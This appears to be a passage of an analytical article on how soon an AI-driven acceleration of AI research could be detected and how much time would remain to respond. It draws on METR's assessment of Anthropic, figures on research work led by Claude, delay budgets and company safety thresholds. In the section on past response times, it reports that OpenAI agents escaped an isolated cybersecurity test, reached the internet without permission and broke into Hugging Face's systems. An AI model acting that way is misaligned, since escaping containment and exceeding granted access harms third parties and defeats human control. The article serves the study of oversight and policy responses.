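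However, companies need computing power not only for training but also for experiments and for running the AI agents that do research. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* warns that shrinking doubling times in algorithmic progress can't show how much of the speed-up came from extra research labour and how much from extra computing power for experiments. If a company doubled both, an observer could see faster progress without knowing whether AI labour alone could sustain it.

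The speed-up also depends on which models are compared, falling from 1.9 to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models in the trend. Globaia says 1.4 may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind in 2025 and has since caught up. But it may be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. METR also acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look fast.

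Anthropic attributed the largest public jump, that of Claude Mythos in spring 2026, to human work without giving details, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*. METR explains the later trend differently. Both explanations can be right, since METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the decision in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR accepts no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models and free usage, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly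 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's estimate is still the best available, because nobody else has published one based on comparable access.

### Activity is easier to measure than speed

Companies can report how much research AI does much sooner than they can report how much faster progress has become. Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task and used Claude to rate how much of each Claude did every month. Claude "leads" a task if it takes a high-level request, does most of the work and leaves a person to approve the result. Globaia gives the monthly shares:

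| Month in 2026 | Share of work that Claude leads |
|---|---|
| March | 1% |
| April | 3% |
| May | 12% |
| June | 14% |
| July | 22% |
| August | 26% |

Anthropic published the August figure on 17 September, less than three weeks after the month ended. It had also checked Claude's ratings against those of its staff. Claude and a staff member gave the same rating 59% of the time, compared with 35% for two staff members rating the same task. But agreement on who did the work doesn't show how much the work contributed.

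The share can't be converted directly into a speed-up either. If it were a share of research time, and Claude did that part instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. METR's rough estimate of AI's contribution is higher, which is possible because AI also helps with tasks that people still lead. By August, AI was collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the work.

Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. According to a comment on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa, if coding had taken half of an engineer's time and each piece of code still needed as much other work, the amount of code could at most have doubled. An eightfold rise means that engineers have changed how they work, perhaps by writing a lot of code that wasn't previously worth the effort. Research could therefore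 have sped up by much less than a factor of eight.

Staff estimates are even further from the measured pace. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers and partly because individual productivity isn't the same as the company's productivity.

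OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, has the same limitation. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. By OpenAI's own measurements, this is a milestone in what AI can do, but it doesn't show how much faster the company's models are improving. OpenAI aims to have a fully fledged AI researcher by March 2028.

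### Has the loop become self-sustaining?

AI can speed up its own progress without the feedback loop sustaining itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a feedback gain of about 0.6, at which the loop would speed up progress by a fixed factor and then stop accelerating it.

METR's finding can be read in the same way. The AI Futures Project takes a twofold speed-up, 80% of it from AI, to mean that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If the pace had settled at that level, and AI had contributed little to the earlier trend, the gain would be about 0.4, well below the 1 needed for a self-sustaining loop.

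But nobody knows whether the pace has settled. A loop with a gain above 1 would also pass through a speed-up of 1.7 on its way to higher ones. In a METR note, two economists who worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They find it hardest to estimate how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress. Both also worked on METR's Anthropic assessment, so the two results aren't fully independent.

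According to Globaia, 2027 would bring roughly two years of progress at the old rate if the change was a one-time jump. For a loop, it cites the AI Futures Project's model, which gives four to five years. The publication *Scheme* points out that METR's data can't yet distinguish between the two. It also considers a single larger training run as an explanation, in which case the lasting speed-up might be only a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

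We can estimate when the data could distinguish steady progress from accelerating progress. Suppose progress starts 2027 at twice the old rate of 15 index points a year. In one case it stays at that doubled rate. In the other, the rate rises by a constant percentage each month, enough to bring four and a half years of progress by December. The following figures are calculated from these assumptions.

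| Months into 2027 | Points gained at a steady pace | Points gained with a loop | Pace with a loop, relative to the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 2.9 times |
| 6 | 15 | 22 | 4.1 times |
| 12 | 30 | 67 | 8.5 times |

After three months, the difference is 1.5 points, which is well within the uncertainty for a single model. After six months, it is seven points, which is probably enough to detect, but by then progress would be about four times as fast as before October 2025. Someone who had to wait for Anthropic to release its models would find out even later.

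Other evidence could arrive sooner than a longer record of scores. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* suggests watching groups with little computing power, such as universities and Chinese companies under export controls. If they continue to make important algorithmic discoveries, experiments probably don't need enormous computing power, and a shortage of chips would be less likely to stop the self-improvement loop. Another sign would be that methods developed in small experiments also work in large models.

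According to the same post, faster coding is a weaker sign. Once AI does all the coding, progress will probably depend on research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. According to Globaia, AI already leads the writing and reviewing of code in tasks compiled by Epoch AI, but people still choose what to work on and how to allocate computing power. A rise in the share of those decisions led by AI would be better evidence about the self-improvement loop than another increase in the amount of code.

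According to the post, existing transparency laws largely don't require companies to disclose this kind of evidence. METR could compare Anthropic's unreleased models because Anthropic invited it in. No outside group has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so a similar acceleration could have begun at either company without the public knowing.

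## How much of the warning time is left for a response?

Once a test detects acceleration, someone has to check the measurements, tell the people who can act and convince them that the signal is real. Those people then have to reach a decision and carry it out. Each step uses up warning time while progress keeps speeding up. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 of them worried that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

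### How long responses have taken

Nobody has yet had to respond to a confirmed runaway, so other events are the only guide. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents got out of an isolated cybersecurity test, reached the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company identified its agents' likely role on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training 29 days later, on 18 August.

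OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models again after finding more problems with its agents, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026), a Greek news report. Press Trust of India traced the second pause to an incident on 20 September, which would mean OpenAI responded within five days, but the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer, which would make the response much slower.

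Laws take longer. Illinois signed an AI audit law in July 2026, but the audits don't start until 2028, at least 17 months later.

None of these were responses to an acceleration in AI research. Acceleration is a statistical claim that people can dispute for months, unlike a break-in, which has a victim and a date. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a closer comparison because METR examined whether progress had sped up. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR took 85 days from the start of its access to publish the assessment.

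Faster research would also give investigators more to examine. InfoCom reports that the Hugging Face attack was so large that independent researchers had to use AI to analyse it. AI could keep measurements of AI progress timely during an intelligence explosion, but people would then have to trust an AI system's account of that progress.

### A delay budget

In the random-arrival model of Li and colleagues, an ideal observer of 10% ideas has 5.6 months left on average after detecting acceleration. The table subtracts plausible delays for a company that acts on its own data and for a government that must wait for the company to publish.

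The company and the government each take two weeks to check the measurements, a month to decide and two weeks to carry out the decision. A month is roughly how long OpenAI took to announce its first pause, and is probably optimistic for a government. The company's leaders also need two weeks to agree that the signal is real. The government also waits two weeks for disclosure, slightly less than Anthropic took to publish its August figures, and then waits for an outside assessment that takes as long as METR's did.

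| Months | Company using its own data | Government using published data |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agreement that the signal is real | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Decision | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Execution | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total delay | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Average time left before blow-up | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Average time left before a tenfold pace | 1.4 | 1.4 months too late |

On average, the government finishes about a week before the blow-up, but the date varies randomly, and the blow-up has a nearly 40% chance of coming first. In the worst 5% of cases, the company has less than two months to spare.

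By the time the company's response takes effect, its software is about 4.6 times better than it was when the alarm went off, and progress is about 5.5 times as fast as it was at the start. A safeguard designed for the models that triggered the alarm might no longer be adequate.

The company could save a month and a half by agreeing in advance which result will trigger which action. It would then need only one month to respond, which would leave 4.6 months before the blow-up and 2.9 before a tenfold pace. It would have to stick to the agreement when the alarm came, but it wouldn't need better statistics.

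The time left for a response depends heavily on how large an improvement each idea brings. If each idea brings a 1% improvement, even the government would have almost five months left after responding. If each idea brings a doubling, only 1.7 months remain on average after detection, so both the company and the government would be too late.

### Responses that must start before detection

Some preparations, such as building secure data centres or negotiating a treaty, could easily take a year. Li and colleagues give a rule for when such a response has to start. If each idea doubles capability and ε is 0.39, there is a 95% chance that the time left is at least 2.148 times the current expected doubling time. A response that takes L months and must be ready in time with 95% probability therefore has to start while

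current doubling time ≥ L/2.148

A twelve-month response can meet the standard only if the doubling time is at least 5.6 months. (This figure is unrelated to the 5.6 months that remain after detection with 10% ideas.) In the example, the doubling time is only 4.5 months on the first day of full automation, so a twelve-month response is already too late. The longest response that could still meet the standard takes 9.7 months.

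A planner who relied on the average time left, 4.2 doubling times, would wait until the doubling time had fallen to 2.8 months. The response would then be late in more than half of cases, because a few cases with much more time left raise the average.

Smaller ideas make the date more predictable, but a twelve-month response still can't wait until the acceleration is detected. With 1% ideas, the same calculation allows the response to start when the doubling time is 3.5 months, about 3.8 months into the explosion, but the ideal observer doesn't detect the acceleration until month 6.6. A twelve-month response would therefore have to start on other evidence, such as the share of research that AI already does.

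The rule assumes that the planner knows ε. Li and colleagues suggest tying plans to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date. This would bring a response forward if progress sped up, but the planner would need an up-to-date measurement.

### Who sees the signal first

Outsiders who see only released models could miss the start of an acceleration if companies keep their best models for internal use. Field and colleagues asked researchers whether AI companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal, 4 expected a public release, and 6 thought it would depend on the company or on government intervention. The figure in the paper's abstract is higher: 17 of all 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for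 internal use. The detailed results don't explain the difference. These opinions date from August and September 2025 and come from a small, non-random sample.

Competition was the most common reason for expecting secrecy, since a company that sells its best research model also speeds up its rivals. Researchers also pointed out that computing power used to serve customers isn't available for research. One estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. But the need to earn revenue and impress investors pushes companies to release what they have.

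A company could also sell a weaker version of its model and keep the full one for itself. The public would still see regular releases and a smooth trend, but that trend could increasingly understate the capability of the model the company was using.

The delay before release could use up the whole warning. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before releasing GPT-4. A delay that long would exceed the 5.6 months in the budget. Rushing releases would shorten it but sacrifice useful testing, so reporting on internal models is a better solution.

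One forecasting researcher in the interviews said that widespread internal-only use of very advanced systems would be a sign of a fast takeoff. An outsider could notice that a company had stopped releasing its best models without knowing how those models scored, although security concerns could also explain the change.

### Company thresholds

Several developers have written self-improvement thresholds into their safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. At that level, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has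 specified adequate safeguards.

The speed test might not trigger a response until very late. Under the smooth growth law, progress that starts at the 2024 pace becomes five times as fast after 13.3 months, 3.3 months before the blow-up. If OpenAI waited another three months to confirm that the pace had lasted, about ten days would remain. The research-scientist test could trigger a response much earlier, but it requires a judgement about the model's abilities that people may dispute.

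Anthropic's policy, as published in 2025, defined a dramatic acceleration as two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year. In the growth law, the pace doubles when 8.3 months remain before the runaway. But progress over the previous 12 months doesn't reach twice the normal amount until month 12.9, when 3.7 months remain and the pace is about 4.5 times what it was at the start. Anthropic avoids some of this lag by also counting projected progress, though a projection is easier to challenge than a measurement.

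Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers to AI progress accelerating substantially from historical rates, without giving a number. This gives the company flexibility, but people could disagree about whether an acceleration is substantial when there is little time left to respond.

Even a numerical threshold doesn't guarantee quick agreement. METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's threshold by a certain date, but Anthropic didn't tell investors to treat it as reached until almost four months later. That delay is longer than the time the budget allows the government to reach agreement.

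### Shortening the delays

Chan and colleagues want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and require regular reports. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) lists four things that companies would have to report:

- the share of research that AI carries out
- the pace of progress
- how the company divides its research spending
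- how it uses AI in high-stakes research decisions

The reports would shorten the disclosure delay, and auditors who already understood a company's data could shorten the dispute over whether a signal is real. If the reports eliminated the delay and the auditors settled the dispute in two weeks, the government in the budget would respond as quickly as the company and have 3.1 months left instead of 0.3.

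The generation times that Ord wants companies to report would also help a government decide how often to check. If training cycles had fallen to weeks, waiting for the next quarterly report would be riskier.

Chan and colleagues also want governments to draw up contingency plans before an explosion begins. Their proposals for controlling one include limiting how fast capabilities may grow and monitoring high-stakes experiments so that someone can stop them. Ord lists similar options, including enforced pauses at certain capability levels and bans on particular approaches to self-improvement. Forethought recommends putting strong technical safeguards in place before AI research is automated, which would make people less dependent on an alarm arriving in time.

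Preparations also have to preserve the ability to respond. According to InfoCom, Chan and colleagues warn that as people withdraw from research, they could lose the expertise needed to fix problems. A company might then detect a runaway promptly but still take much longer than two weeks to respond usefully.

### What slowing down buys

A response could aim to create more time. In the growth law, research labour enters as E^λ, where λ is the returns to research labour. If a company permanently moves a share θ of its AI research workforce away from improving capabilities, the time left is multiplied by

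(1 − θ)^−λ

With λ at 1.40, halving research effort multiplies the time left by 2^1.4, or about 2.6. The next table shows the effect of a cut made at detection and of one made after the company's two-and-a-half-month delay.

| Cut in research effort | Time left multiplied by | Time left if the cut comes at detection | Time left if it comes 2.5 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.16 | 6.4 months | 3.5 months |
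| 50% | 2.64 | 14.7 months | 8.1 months |
| 75% | 6.96 | 38.7 months | 21.3 months |

Halving effort at detection adds about nine months to the warning time, but waiting until after the delay to do so adds only five. The government, with 0.3 months left, would gain less than two weeks from the same cut. A complete two-week pause adds just two weeks whenever it happens, because growth resumes where it stopped.

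These multipliers depend on λ, whose value is uncertain. If λ were 1, halving effort would only double the time left. The formula also assumes that every developer contributing to the runaway reduces its effort. If one company slows down and its competitors don't, the industry may gain little time.

A fixed cut delays the blow-up but doesn't prevent it. Li and colleagues calculate that to turn the blow-up into ordinary exponential growth, the company would have to keep increasing the share it diverts, from 47% when capability is ten times its starting level to 85% when it is a thousand times that level.

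Even that might not let safety research keep up. Li and colleagues give an example in which the diverted share rises towards 100% and capability grows only exponentially, but oversight still falls further behind. In that example, extra labour adds little to oversight research, whose problems quickly get harder. They caution that safety spending can still help during the limited period that matters for a response. So a company should measure whether the extra time is improving its safeguards.

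### Acting on a weak signal

An observer can get an earlier alarm by accepting more mistakes. With 10% ideas, allowing error rates of 20% instead of 5% reduces the number of ideas needed from 30 to about 20, according to the cube-root formula. That leaves about eight months instead of 5.6, and the extra time is roughly as long as the company's entire response.

But many more alarms would be false. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any alarm, that a runaway has begun. An alarm with 5% error rates would raise that chance to 68%. One with 20% error rates would raise it to only 31%, so more than two thirds of such alarms would be false. Acting on the weaker alarm would still be worthwhile if the harm it prevented in a real case were more than about 2.2 times the harm done by acting unnecessarily.

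A limit on the pace of progress has the same problem. In the growth law, capability initially rises by about 17% a month. Suppose a regulator sets the limit at 25% a month and compares monthly readings that are typically off by 10%. If growth stayed steady, the measured increase would still exceed the limit in about 31% of months. Applying the limit to average monthly growth over six months would reduce this to about 0.2%. But if progress were accelerating, the six-month average wouldn't typically exceed the limit until month 8, nearly three months after the true pace had.

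A false alarm could do serious harm. A company that stopped training in response might lose customers and researchers to a less careful competitor. The public would wait longer for useful discoveries. After several false alarms, people might ignore a real one. Some of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues worried that a fixed "red line", a limit that triggers a major response, could block valuable work if the capability it prohibited turned out to be harmless. Others doubted that anyone could enforce one without intrusive surveillance.

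One interviewee also said that the more precisely a threshold specifies a test score, the less closely it may match the danger it is meant to catch. A vague threshold avoids that problem, but people could spend months arguing over whether a model had crossed it.

International coordination would reduce the risk of losing ground to a competitor, but it could take far longer than the time available. Chan and colleagues call for international agreements. However, InfoCom reports that President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global scheme to control AI.

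These objections apply most strongly to long pauses and permanent bans, and much less to giving auditors access, measuring more often or preparing a pause that might never be needed. Five of the interviewees clearly preferred transparency to rigid limits, often without being asked. A weak signal could justify the smaller steps, while a pause could wait for stronger evidence. If auditors are already at work and the conditions for a pause are settled, more time is left to act once that evidence arrives.
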